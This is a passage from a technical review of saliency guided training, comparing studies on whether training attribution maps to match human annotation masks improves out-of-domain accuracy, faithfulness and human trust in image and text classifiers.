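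One reason is the choice of λ. The team tried values from 0.6 to 1.4 and picked the one with the lowest classification loss, which favours a weak penalty. Rollout's explanation loss was about 0.06, while a network guessing between two classes has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Under Ross and colleagues' rule of making the two terms roughly equal, λ would have been near ten. When the team raised λ as high as 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum, but the classification loss rose, more for rollout than for attention.

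### Constrained training changes the other maps too

To see what happens when the trained map really does match the marks, Ferreira and colleagues turned the penalty into a requirement:

minimise the task loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They first trained networks on the explanation loss alone to find how low it could go, then set the bound b close to that value. During training, a multiplier replaces the fixed λ and grows while the network violates the bound.

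| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6* | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1* | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5* | 74.8 | 64.8 |

DecompX maps did not change even when the attention map matched the marks almost perfectly. Constraining rollout, however, moved every map towards the marks. For ALTI this is partly because it combines layers in much the same way as rollout, but gradient × input works quite differently and its agreement with the marks still rose by 17 points. With rollout constrained, the rank correlation between the networks' DecompX maps and those of ordinary networks fell from 0.64 to 0.19, so the constrained networks had clearly changed what they used on SST.

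The change carried over unevenly to other texts. On the 50 Yelp reviews, constraining rollout raised the DecompX score from 60.3 to 67.9. On Movies, where ALTI and DecompX required too much computation to run, the scores of the two untrained maps rose by little more than a point.

### Accuracy on other datasets

The next table gives F1 averaged over the two classes. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 15 networks, which measures how much individual networks vary, not how uncertain the average is.

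| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
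| Constrained, attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Joint training on attention raised the average on all four out-of-domain sets, but only the Yelp gain is more than twice its standard error. Much of the improvement probably came from fewer bad runs, since the spreads are smaller.

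The much better attention map may not explain this gain, because the untrained maps give little sign that these networks relied more on the marked words. Constrained training on attention gives further reason for doubt, since it improved the attention map by another nine points, yet the gain in F1 disappeared and three of the four out-of-domain scores fell below those of ordinary training. A network's map can therefore become much more plausible without a matching change in what the network uses, and the network can do better on new data for some other reason.

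Ferreira and colleagues also argue that relying too much on the marked words harms out-of-domain performance, because the networks that relied on them most did worse. This is less certain, since constraining rollout lowered scores by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.4 to 2.5 points elsewhere. The networks got worse in general, not especially on unfamiliar text. The tight constraint may have made the task harder to learn, or the heuristic marks may leave out useful words. Gradient × input was also unstable under the constraint. Only about one seed in three reached low values of both losses, so the team had to train extra networks to get 15 that did.

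Among networks trained with the same method, those with more plausible maps did not classify new text better. Neither accuracy nor plausibility on SST predicted which networks would do well on new text, so a developer with only SST data could not have picked them out.

### The larger gains in ER-Test

ER-Test, by Joshi and colleagues, had reported much larger out-of-domain gains from the same pretrained network, also trained on SST. The table compares the two studies' results where they used the same explanation loss and test sources. ER-Test reports accuracy and the later study reports F1, but the two metrics are close here because the classes are balanced.

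| Trained map | Test set | ER-Test, 3 seeds | Ferreira and colleagues, 15 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Movies | 89.8 ± 6.8 → 96.2 ± 2.0 | 91.0 ± 4.4 → 93.1 ± 2.4 |
| Attention | Yelp | 92.1 ± 2.7 → 94.8 ± 0.2 | 94.4 ± 1.0 → 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| Gradient × input | Movies | 89.8 ± 6.8 → 95.5 ± 1.3 | 91.0 ± 4.4 → 91.1 ± 3.4 |
| Gradient × input | Yelp | 92.1 ± 2.7 → 94.6 ± 0.3 | 94.4 ± 1.0 → 94.7 ± 0.5 |

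Both studies found almost no change on SST, higher averages on unseen reviews, and less variation between runs. Their estimates of the gain differ, particularly for gradient × input. The 15-seed estimates are more reliable, because with three seeds one poor ordinary network can make a method look several points better. The attention gain on Movies is only about 1.6 standard errors in either study.

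ER-Test has stronger evidence, from a task that Ferreira and colleagues did not try. Joshi and colleagues trained networks on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI, which has the same sentence-pair task but different texts. Applying the order loss to gradient × input raised F1 from 46.2 to 55.3, a gain of nearly three standard errors. The same loss lowered average accuracy on Movies from 89.8% to 84.5%, so the best loss depends on the task.

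The gains may also depend on the network. Kamp and colleagues found the 14% gain for arguments on unfamiliar topics in only one of their four networks, BERT.

ER-Test also includes contrast sets, in which people edit a test example just enough to change its label. A network passes only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. On film reviews, the pass rate rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradient × input. The pass rate is a better test than ordinary accuracy of whether a network relies on the right reasons, because a cue that survives the edit now goes with the wrong label. But a network that is more accurate for any reason will also pass more often, and accuracy on the original reviews rose by 2.7 points.

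Two other results make it harder to attribute the improvement to the human marks. On unseen reviews, masks built from lists of emotional words worked about as well as the SST marks. Marking more sentences also did not reliably help. Accuracy on Movies was 89.8% with no marks, 92.4% with marks on a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50%, and 95.5% with all of them. A steady benefit from learning which words matter would not produce this pattern, though noise across three seeds could.

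Joshi and colleagues also timed annotators, who took 110 seconds to mark the evidence in a sentence and 141 seconds to choose its label. They estimate that half an hour of marking (16 sentences) was about as useful, on average, as 24 hours of labelling (615 new sentences). On the contrast sets, however, the half hour of marking raised the pass rate only from 71.8% to 72.2%, with standard deviations of several points.

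### When the second map misses a change

Later studies have found the same gap between attribution maps that were used in training and those that were not. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) tuned language models so that their written explanations drew on the same input words as their answers. Improvements measured with the attribution method used in training did not reliably appear under LIME.

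*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words. Training BERT's attention on the SST marks raised the attention map's AUC from 0.49 to 0.83, but SHAP's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Average F1 was 0.89 with ordinary training, 0.92 with human marks and 0.90 with randomly chosen words. Across the paper's datasets, random words often helped about as much as human marks. The team attributes this to added noise that limits overfitting.

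They then added a shortcut to some of 500 film reviews by changing the punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. When 75% of the reviews had this cue, an ordinary BERT scored an F1 of only 0.55 on unaltered reviews. Training attention with a squared-error loss raised this to 0.83 with human marks, but only to 0.57 with random words. The network had evidently learned more from the text itself, but it still relied on the shortcut, because its F1 was still 0.01 on reviews where the punctuation indicated the opposite label. DeBERTa, a newer network, improved on those reviews too. With an absolute-error loss, its F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human marks and to 0.20 with random words.

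SHAP's agreement with the marks did not reflect these improvements. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the network's reasoning changed only subtly or that SHAP could not detect the change. AUC may also be too insensitive to show it. Their film reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked and 456 are not. If 20 of the unmarked tokens are punctuation, moving all 20 from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the order in only 20/456 of the marked–unmarked pairs. AUC would then rise by only about 0.04, even if the network had stopped using the shortcut entirely.

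## Do people find the maps more useful?

Ross and colleagues define a model as interpretable if it explains its predictions in a form that humans can understand, but they did not test their explanations on readers. They write that input gradients and LIME both "let users detect this issue" on Decoy MNIST, but their evidence is example maps that they examined themselves. Ghaeini and colleagues also did not test readers and inspected their example sentences themselves. Ismail and colleagues base their claim of better interpretability on automatic scores and example maps.

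Researchers can compute a map's sparsity and its overlap with an annotation mask without showing the map to anyone, so these scores are only indirect evidence of whether people find it more useful. A map with fewer highlighted pixels, or one that matches the mask, may well be easier to read.

Studies with readers can also differ in what they measure. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation or feel they understand it, and trust is whether they are willing to rely on the network. Task success is whether the explanation helps them do something with a checkable answer, such as spotting a shortcut or predicting an error. A reader can be satisfied with a map and trust the network but still fail at the task.

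### When shorter explanations stop helping

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested the assumption that brief explanations are easier to use. They built a classifier that selects a fixed share of a text's words and predicts from those alone. They then showed 110 crowd workers only the selected words from 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly, and asked them to guess whether each review was positive or negative. For comparison, workers also saw reviews with the same share of words chosen at random.

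When people saw only 10% of the words, they matched the model's label 61% of the time with words the model selected and 63% of the time with random words. With 40% of the words, F1 was about 0.8 for the model's selection and 0.7 for random words, and longer selections added little. Very short selections can leave out context that changes a word's meaning, for example by keeping "life-affirming" and dropping the "not" before it.

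The two-point difference at 10% is small, and Shen and colleagues' significance test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. The task is also a weak test of whether people understood the model. The model had classified every review correctly, so a worker who just judged the reviewer's opinion would match its answers. The results show that making an explanation sparser can make it less useful, but they are not direct evidence against saliency guided training, because a saliency map normally leaves the rest of the text visible.

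### Judging altered digits

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained the networks for their pilot study with the Ross penalty on every pixel, although most of their paper uses double backpropagation.

Each of the 11 participants saw 30 images of handwritten digits from MNIST or house numbers from SVHN. An attack had altered each image until a network classified it as a particular wrong digit, the target. The attacks fooled three networks: an ordinary one, one trained with the gradient penalty, and one trained with distillation, another defence against such attacks. Participants did not know the original digit. They gave the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would most plausibly predict, or answered that no label fitted.

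The table shows how often people chose the target as the most plausible label and how often the network's mistake counted as reasonable. A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant listed the target as plausible or found the image unrecognisable.

| Network | MNIST, target chosen | MNIST, reasonable | SVHN, target chosen | SVHN, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
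| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The percentages imply only 50 to 60 judgements per network and dataset. On MNIST, for example, people chose the target about nine times for the penalised network and once for the ordinary one. The two networks' differences in reasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

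The connection to saliency maps is indirect. The attacks use gradients to decide which pixels to change, so if the altered image looks like the target digit to a person, the gradients probably point to strokes that people would recognise. But no participant saw a gradient map. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps only by eye, and acknowledge that this does not support any quantitative claim. In his thesis, Ross says he would like to conclude that the penalised networks are "right for better reasons", but that fully testing this would take a larger and more rigorous study with people.

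### The 2026 user study

In a more recent study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) did show people gradient maps. They compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones, which learn to classify images correctly despite small worst-case changes. One of these also had a smoothing block, which blurs the network's early feature maps with a Gaussian filter and adds the result to the originals. None of the networks used an annotation mask or an explanation loss, but the study is still relevant because adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser, which is also a goal of saliency guided training.

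The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each saw 60 plain input-gradient maps, one from each of the three networks for ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images. The maps appeared in random order, and participants weren't told which network produced each one. For each map, they rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that, based on the explanation, they trusted the classification. Bhusal and colleagues call the first rating sufficiency, but it is unrelated to the deletion test of that name. At the end, participants saw the three maps for an image side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

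The table combines the ratings with automatic measurements of the same kinds of network. Faithfulness here is a removal score similar to comprehensiveness, so higher is better.

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial + smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
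| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, Fashion-MNIST | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Students clearly preferred the maps from the adversarially trained networks. Smoothing made the maps seem more informative, but it raised trust by only 0.06 points. Even the best trust rating was close to 3, the neutral midpoint of the scale.

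The p-values that Bhusal and colleagues report, some below 10⁻⁷⁰, should carry little weight. Their analysis of variance treats ratings as independent, although each student gave many of them. The reported test statistics and p-values also correspond to about 840 ratings per question, whereas 65 people rating 60 maps each would give 3,900. Still, the general preference is probably real, because a difference of about one point on a five-point scale is large.

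Trust rose while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten points, so the networks with the more trusted maps made roughly twice as many mistakes. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs that was not part of the user study, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.6% with adversarial training and smoothing. These networks do deserve more trust for resisting attacks far better, but the students could not see this in a map of a single unaltered image. Bhusal and colleagues do not report separate ratings for correct and incorrect classifications, so readers cannot tell whether better-looking maps helped anyone distinguish the two.

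Faithfulness hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST and improved slightly on CIFAR-10. The preferred maps were therefore no less faithful by this measure, but faithfulness can't explain most of the increase in trust. The students' comments suggest that they trusted the smoothed maps more because of how they looked. They called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. People can judge both qualities by looking at the picture, without knowing how the network works.

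The preferred maps also did worse on one measure of stability, the ratio of the change in a map to the change in the network's raw scores. Lower is better, and on Fashion-MNIST the ratio was 11.0 for the ordinary network, 13.1 with adversarial training and 11.8 with smoothing. Students could not have noticed this, because they never saw maps for two slightly different versions of the same image.

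### Preferences for networks trained on human marks

Two earlier studies asked people about networks trained on human marks. Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT to a network that writes image captions, then showed 42 crowd workers its maps beside those of the original network. Each pair of maps explained the same word in the same correct caption, so caption quality could not affect the choice. Workers found the HINT network more reasonable in 49.9% of 1,000 responses and the original in 33.1%.

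They ran a similar comparison for visual question answering, using attention maps instead of gradients. HINT was favoured in 31% of responses and the original network in 16.5%, leaving about half with no preference. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that looking at appropriate regions makes the model more trustworthy, but the workers judged only how reasonable the model seemed. There is also reason for caution because Shrestha and colleagues found in control experiments that HINT improved accuracy on VQA-CP just as much when its human scores were random.

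For text, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that weight the sentences of a film review before combining them. One learned the weights from human rationales and the other without them. Workers saw two copies of each review, each with one network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. They preferred the rationale-trained network for 43% of reviews and the other network for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%.

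This is fairly good evidence that training on rationales produces explanations that people find more convincing. Workers preferred the other network's highlights to random sentences by 57% to 16%, so it was not a trivially weak baseline. But the comparison covers only the 166 reviews that both networks classified correctly, and workers knew the classification before they chose. They were judging how well a sentence supports a given answer, which they could do without knowing whether the network had relied on it.

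### Spotting a shortcut or predicting an error

No published experiment seems to test whether maps from a mask-trained network help people perform tasks like these, although a more extensive search might find one. The available evidence on these tasks comes from other networks and suggests that a map can contain useful information that people fail to use.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified images of sky or bamboo with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. Participants looked at attribution maps and rated how likely they would be to recommend the model. Their ratings for this network varied widely, and they rejected it less firmly than they did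 networks with other kinds of bug. The researchers concluded that even if an attribution method can reveal a shortcut, people may not make reliable decisions with it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more extreme example. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from heat maps whether a network relied on a shortcut. It succeeded with very high certainty even on heat maps of images from unrelated classes without the shortcut, where the researchers saw no obvious signal that a person could use. Information that a trained classifier can use may therefore be useless to a human reader.

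Decoy MNIST could be used to test directly whether the maps of mask-trained networks help people. Participants could look at a digit and its saliency map, then predict what the network would answer if the grey square changed shade. Their predictions would be checked against the network's actual output. The test should include networks that stopped using the square and networks that still use it despite a clean map. A group without maps would show how well people can guess from the image alone. If the maps help, participants who see them should predict both kinds of network more accurately, not just rate the networks with cleaner maps higher.

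### Why more trust can be harmful

People who check a network's decisions can use a strange-looking map as a warning. Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 cases wrong because of a shortcut, and its maps highlight the shortcut in 15 of them. A careful reader could catch those 15 mistakes. If training then makes the maps always highlight the marked evidence without changing the predictions, the network still makes 20 mistakes, but the maps no longer help the reader catch any of them. Higher trust would make this worse, because people would check fewer decisions by other means.

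This concern is realistic, because in Ferreira and colleagues' attention-trained networks, the attention maps came to match the human marks while most other maps hardly changed. For the same reason, a developer might approve a network for deployment that they would have rejected if they had seen an ugly but faithful map.

Strout and colleagues noticed a possible case of this in the reviews that both their networks misclassified. The rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other network highlighted more sentences that supported the correct answer. The reported accuracies imply only about nine such reviews, and the researchers call the analysis too small to be conclusive. If the pattern holds more widely, the explanations that workers preferred for correct predictions would also make wrong predictions harder to notice.

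## A 2026 benchmark of map quality and shortcut use

How far readers can trust a saliency map depends on how closely it follows the network's behaviour, which is easiest to measure when researchers plant the shortcut themselves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted several kinds of shortcut and trained image classifiers with four losses. They then measured accuracy, shortcut use, plausibility and faithfulness on the same networks.

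### Clothes on photographs

Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST in front of a photograph from CIFAR-10, and the network has to identify which of ten classes the clothing belongs to. The team resized and rotated the item at random and placed it anywhere in the image. The annotation mask is 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere.

The shortcut is a coloured patch, a type of background photograph (shirts might usually appear in front of ships, for example) or a colour cast over the whole image. In training, it matches the clothing 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. One test set keeps the same rate, and the other assigns the shortcut at random, so it matches only 10% of the time. A network that used only a 95% shortcut would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second.

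Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and relates them through attention. Each dataset had 20,000 training images. The team ran every setting of every loss with five random seeds, and ordinary training with ten.

### Four losses from one mask

The losses are the four terms that VisFIS adds together. The team also tested each one alone, added to the cross-entropy with a weight of λ. In the table, E is the mask and y the correct label. The image x_e keeps the object and replaces everything else with the dataset's mean colour. The image x_u keeps the background and covers the object with a disc, because a shoe-shaped hole would still reveal the answer. The map ξ holds the absolute input gradients for the correct class, scaled to a standard size.

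| Loss | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground-only training | cross-entropy of f(x_e) and y | Classify the object without its background |
| Uncertainty | KL divergence between f(x_u) and equal probabilities | Be unsure without the object |
| Invariance | Σ_i ξ_i (1 − E_i) | Have no gradient outside the object |
| Alignment | 1 − cos(ξ, E) | Have a map shaped like the object |

The Invariance loss is the closest to the Ross penalty, but it depends on the irrelevant features' share of the map rather than the size of their gradients. In the three-feature model, with feature 2 as the object, the gradients have sizes in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5. If the map sums to 1, the Invariance loss is (2 + 0.5)/3.5 = 0.714. Halving every weight would lower the Ross penalty by making the model less confident, but would leave the Invariance loss at 0.714.

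Because the map is scaled, the loss falls when the gradient on the object grows, even if the network relies on the shortcut as much as before. Changing the weight of the true evidence from −1 to 4 reduces the loss to 0.385, while the shortcut still adds 2 to the raw score. A weight of −4 gives the same map, because ξ discards signs, but it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.818 to 0.182. The cross-entropy would normally prevent a change to −4, but not one to 4.

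Alignment is stricter than Invariance because its cosine reaches 1 only when the map covers the object evenly. If a map gives equal scores to a quarter of the object's pixels and zero to everything else, its Invariance loss is 0 but its Alignment loss is 0.5.

### Accuracy when the shortcut is random

Foreground-only training produced the largest average gain in accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, up to 4.8 points. The two losses on the map, Invariance and Alignment, produced average gains of at most 1.6 points. All of these networks had the same masks, so the difference comes from how training used them. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) similarly compares a different loss on the map with control networks that use the same masks only to alter the training images.

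Foreground-only training works well on patches because it removes them, so the network must learn to recognise clothing to lower its loss on images that contain only the object. The full images still contain the patch, and using it still lowers the ordinary loss. This may be why the network does not always stop using the shortcut completely. Backgrounds are also easy to remove, and foreground-only training helped against many of them.

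A colour cast is harder to correct because it also tints the clothing, so the tint remains when the background is cut away. If the tint matches the class in 95% of images, a network that relies on it can still classify 95% of the foreground-only images correctly. Invariance and Alignment have the same problem. The network can use the tint in the clothing's pixels, which keeps the gradients inside the mask and the map plausible. Recolouring the training images at random would break the link between tint and class, but someone would first have to suspect that link.

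These gains look somewhat larger than a developer could expect because of how λ was chosen. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 1. For the main comparisons, they kept the value with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test set, although they describe tuning on validation data in their appendix. A developer facing an unknown shortcut would have no such test set. Picking the best of several noisy results also inflates the gain. If the average of five runs had a standard error of one point, choosing the best of five equally good values would add about 1.2 points by chance. That could account for much of a 1.6-point gain, but a smaller share of a 4.8-point gain.

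The range of λ may have put Invariance at a disadvantage. The Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the transformer. Ross and colleagues' rule of making the two terms roughly equal would then require a λ near 100, but the largest value tested was 1. Dembinsky and colleagues defend their range by noting that small values already changed the maps and larger ones added little. But a map can stop changing before the network's behaviour does, so a stronger penalty might still have raised accuracy.

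The images are also artificial, with exact outlines and shortcuts that the team controlled. On real images, foreground-only training can discard useful context. In the X-ray experiments by Viviano and colleagues, it helped when the hospital or viewing direction was a misleading cue. Without such a cue, it reduced AUC from 0.93 to 0.90 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.50 (chance) for pneumonia. The Ross penalty left these scores almost unchanged, at 0.93 and 0.75. Dembinsky and colleagues probably reduced the risk of losing useful context by keeping the ordinary loss on full images, whereas Viviano and colleagues trained only on images with a shuffled background.

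### Objects alone and shortcuts alone

A network can score higher on the random-shortcut test because it ignores the shortcut or because it has become better at recognising clothing in general. To distinguish these, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on images showing only the object and images showing only the shortcut. In the shortcut-only images, the shortcut always indicated one class, so a network that relied on it completely could score 100%, while one that ignored it should score about 10%. A network's foreground preference is its accuracy on the object-only images minus its accuracy on the shortcut-only images.

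The ordinary ResNet-18 relied mainly on the patch at every strength, even when the patch matched the clothing only half the time. With backgrounds and colour casts, it mostly used the clothing at the lowest strength and used the shortcut more as the match became more reliable.

Foreground-only training shifted the network towards the object most consistently, especially for patches and for backgrounds strongly linked to the class. The two losses on the map had smaller and less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often also lowered accuracy on the object alone. If accuracy fell from 70% to 50% on the object alone and from 50% to 30% on the shortcut alone, the foreground preference would stay at 20 points even though the network had become worse at recognising clothing.

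Some of these improvements follow directly from what the losses train the network to do. Foreground-only training uses the same kind of image as the object-only test, so the network may score higher partly because it is used to blank backgrounds. *VisFIS* provides some evidence for this. Hiding random regions in training raised its accuracy on the marked regions alone from 48.8% to 73.6%, close to the 76.9% from hiding the unmarked ones. Similarly, the Uncertainty loss trains the network to be unsure when the object is missing, as it is in the shortcut-only test.

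The team also combined all four losses, as in VisFIS, using the λ they had chosen for each separately. The combination often greatly reduced accuracy on patches and backgrounds alone, but it did not always give the best accuracy on the random-shortcut test. That test is the better guide to behaviour because none of the losses trains on it directly. Choosing the four λ values together might have improved the combination.

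Dembinsky and colleagues leave training on deliberately uninformative masks to future work. Without that control, they can't rule out that some of the benefit of foreground-only training comes from hiding parts of the image, no matter which parts. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the method worked best where the mask could remove the shortcut.

### Agreement with the object mask

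Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility mainly by Importance Mass, the share of a map's total importance that lies inside the object. Invariance and Alignment raised it most, by up to 14 points on average. Foreground-only training produced smaller gains, and Uncertainty had no consistent effect. Neither Invariance nor Alignment improved accuracy the most.

Points of importance and points of accuracy are different units, so the gap between 14 and 1.6 means little by itself. The 14 points are also unsurprising for the input gradient, because the score measures almost exactly what training optimised. If a map adds up to 1, the Invariance loss equals 1 minus its Importance Mass. The score differs only in using test images and the class the network predicts rather than the correct one. Choosing λ by accuracy probably limited the map scores, since the gains became more consistent when the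 team chose it by plausibility.

Overlap with the object's shape improved less reliably. The maps had more of their importance inside the outline but did not always look more like the clothing.

#### Why the gains carry over unevenly

The team computed every score with six attribution methods. Three use gradients: the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The other three hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion hides one square of pixels at a time, while LIME and SHAP hide combinations of larger regions. Importance Mass rose similarly for all three gradient methods, but the rise was smaller and less consistent for the others.

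We would expect this from a loss on the input gradient. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both average that gradient over altered versions of the image, so a network with smaller gradients outside the object will usually get a better map from either. Removing a whole region is a much larger change, and as in the earlier step function example, the output can be flat around an image and still change a great deal when a cue disappears. The regions are also coarse, so when one crosses the object's edge, both sides receive the importance assigned to it.

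The X-ray experiments compare GradMask, which trains on input gradients, with the activation-difference method, which does not use a map. For enlarged hearts, the table gives the overlap between the expert mask and three kinds of map.

| Training | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GradMask | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activation difference | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

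GradMask improved the two gradient maps by 0.17 but the occlusion map by only 0.09, while the activation-difference method improved all three by 0.21 to 0.25. This suggests that the uneven gains come at least partly from training on one kind of map, not only from occlusion being a cruder measure. Dembinsky and colleagues used the input gradient in every loss that involved a map, so their results do not show whether training on occlusion or LIME maps would change behaviour more.

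A saliency map may still highlight a shortcut after the network has stopped using it. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, measured how much of the grey square in Decoy MNIST each map highlighted. The Ross penalty reduced this from 41.3% to zero for Integrated Gradients, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network still relied on the wrong evidence. However, its accuracy with random squares was 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without squares, so the remaining highlights may be errors in the maps. Adding a penalty on Grad-CAM maps reduced the 13.3% to 3.1% and lowered accuracy slightly, to 98.1%.

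### When the map moves further than the behaviour

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels in steps of 5% and checked whether the network still predicted the same class. They did this once from the highest-scored pixels down and once from the lowest-scored up. If M_i and L_i are 1 while the prediction survives step i and 0 afterwards, the score over n steps is

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

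DDS stands for Decaying Degradation Score, and higher scores are better. The cubic weight makes early steps matter most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17. For LIME and SHAP, each step replaces one region instead of 5% of the pixels.

Improving accuracy or plausibility did not reliably raise DDS. In the ResNet-18, Invariance and Alignment raised it in some cases, mainly for gradient maps, while foreground-only training often lowered it. With the strongest background shortcut, foreground-only training raised both accuracy and foreground preference but lowered DDS for all six attribution methods. The transformer's scores rose more often, particularly where they started low, but no loss was consistently best.

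On ResNet-18 networks with the strongest patch shortcut, training with the combined loss raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test. The network relied more on the object and less on the patch, and the maps moved towards the object, but DDS fell across the attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the maps more than it changed the network's behaviour. The ordinary network's map was faithful because it showed the patch the network relied on. The retrained network still responded to the patch to some extent, but its map drew attention away from it.

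DDS can also fall when the map is perfect, because a network that uses more evidence can keep its prediction after more pixels are removed. Suppose an ordinary network relies entirely on a patch that covers less than 5% of the image. Removing the highest-scored pixels changes its prediction at the first step, and the score is about 5.5. A better network might use an object that covers a quarter of the image and change its prediction only at the third step. With an equally accurate map, its score would be about 3.65.

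This could explain some of the falls after foreground-only training. That loss also trains the network on images in which most pixels have the mean colour, and the main version of DDS replaces pixels with that colour. Results were similar when the team added random noise instead, so the choice of colour does not fully explain the falls.

A map can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. But it adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient, so a map based on a single logit can take almost any form.

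Suppose a shortcut s is 1 in images of class A and −1 in images of class B, and the network's logits are s for A and −s for B. Adding −|s| to both gives

z_A = s − |s|, z_B = −s − |s|

In images of class A, z_A is now 0 and stays 0 when s changes slightly. The same is true of z_B in images of class B. The gradient of the correct class's logit is therefore zero on the shortcut in every training image, and so is a loss that penalises that gradient there. Yet z_A − z_B is still 2s, so the network relies on the shortcut exactly as before. The Ross penalty would still be positive (2.32 at s = 1), because it uses log probabilities, which do not change when the same function is added to every logit.

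This matters for the benchmark because all six attribution methods explain the logit of the predicted class. Occlusion would also miss the shortcut in this example, because setting s to 0 leaves z_A at 0 even though the probability of class A falls from 0.881 to 0.5. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy when removing pixels, and DDS is consistent with this because it checks the predicted class. There is no direct evidence that the benchmark's networks learned such a solution. Maps of the log probability could reveal one, because the added function cancels out.
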